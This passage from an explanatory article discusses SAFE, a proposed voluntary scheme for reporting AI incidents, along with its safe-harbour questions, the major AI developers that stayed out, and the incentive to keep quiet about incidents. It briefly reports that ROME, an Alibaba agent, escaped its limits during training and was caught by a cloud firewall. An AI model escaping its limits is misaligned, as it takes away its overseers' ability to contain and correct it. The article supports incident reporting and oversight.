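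An industry alliance can't grant immunity, so lawmakers would have to provide any protection. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, thinks they would be hard to persuade after the summer's incidents. A narrower protection may be easier to defend. Congress could stop courts and regulators from using a SAFE report as evidence while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. Priya's colleagues could still sue over the leaked salaries, and the supplier would have one less reason to stay silent.

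A safe harbour for companies that report their own incidents would not protect outside researchers, who risk legal trouble merely for probing a system. They need their own safe harbour, and *FLARE-AI* treats protection for good-faith research as essential.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out

The day after the alliance launched, Muncaster (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that some well-known companies were missing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by the time the alliance proposed SAFE a week later. OpenAI and Anthropic still had not joined when the Linux Foundation took over in September, according to the technology site The Stack.

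This gap is serious because these companies hold the training records and internal logs needed to explain why a model misbehaved. Hugging Face could report what an intruder did on its servers but not how the developer had rewarded the model.

The three absent companies cooperate elsewhere. They all signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, as did four of SAFE's five lead drafters (all but Nvidia). They also took part in the consultation on FLARE-AI. In September, OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Publishing these incidents is valuable, and anyone can read them without joining a group. But a company that reports under its own framework chooses what counts as an incident, and outsiders can't easily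 compare its cases with a competitor's.

SAFE could still be useful without these developers. Its proposed members include cloud providers, independent researchers and companies that use agents, and many failures come from permissions and tools that the model's developer doesn't control. SAFE could start with these failures and would have more to offer the big developers once it had a record of cases.

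### Depending on volunteers

A company that joins SAFE could still keep quiet about an incident. Members would agree to the deadlines, but the Linux Foundation describes SAFE as focused on shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. A company might lose some goodwill by missing a deadline, but it might lose nothing if it never admitted to the incident.

NASA's system is voluntary too, but Flores points out that air traffic controllers can often see when an aircraft is in the wrong place, so a pilot who stays silent may be caught anyway. With AI, he says, the public often knows nothing until the provider chooses to tell it. His example is ROME, an Alibaba agent that escaped its limits during training. Alibaba's researchers mentioned the escape in a much longer paper, and by his account the media didn't notice for months. Accascina called this a very good point and replied only that SAFE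 would at least offer a common system of record, which doesn't exist now.

SAFE may better address developers' incentive to stay silent because its proposed members include hosting and cloud companies. These companies can sometimes see an agent's unusual traffic before its developer does, much as an air traffic controller can see an aircraft stray off course. By Flores's account, a cloud firewall caught ROME, and the team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. If hosting and cloud companies joined and reported what they saw, a developer would have less to gain from silence. However, the companies would have to report on their own customers, and their contracts may well forbid it.
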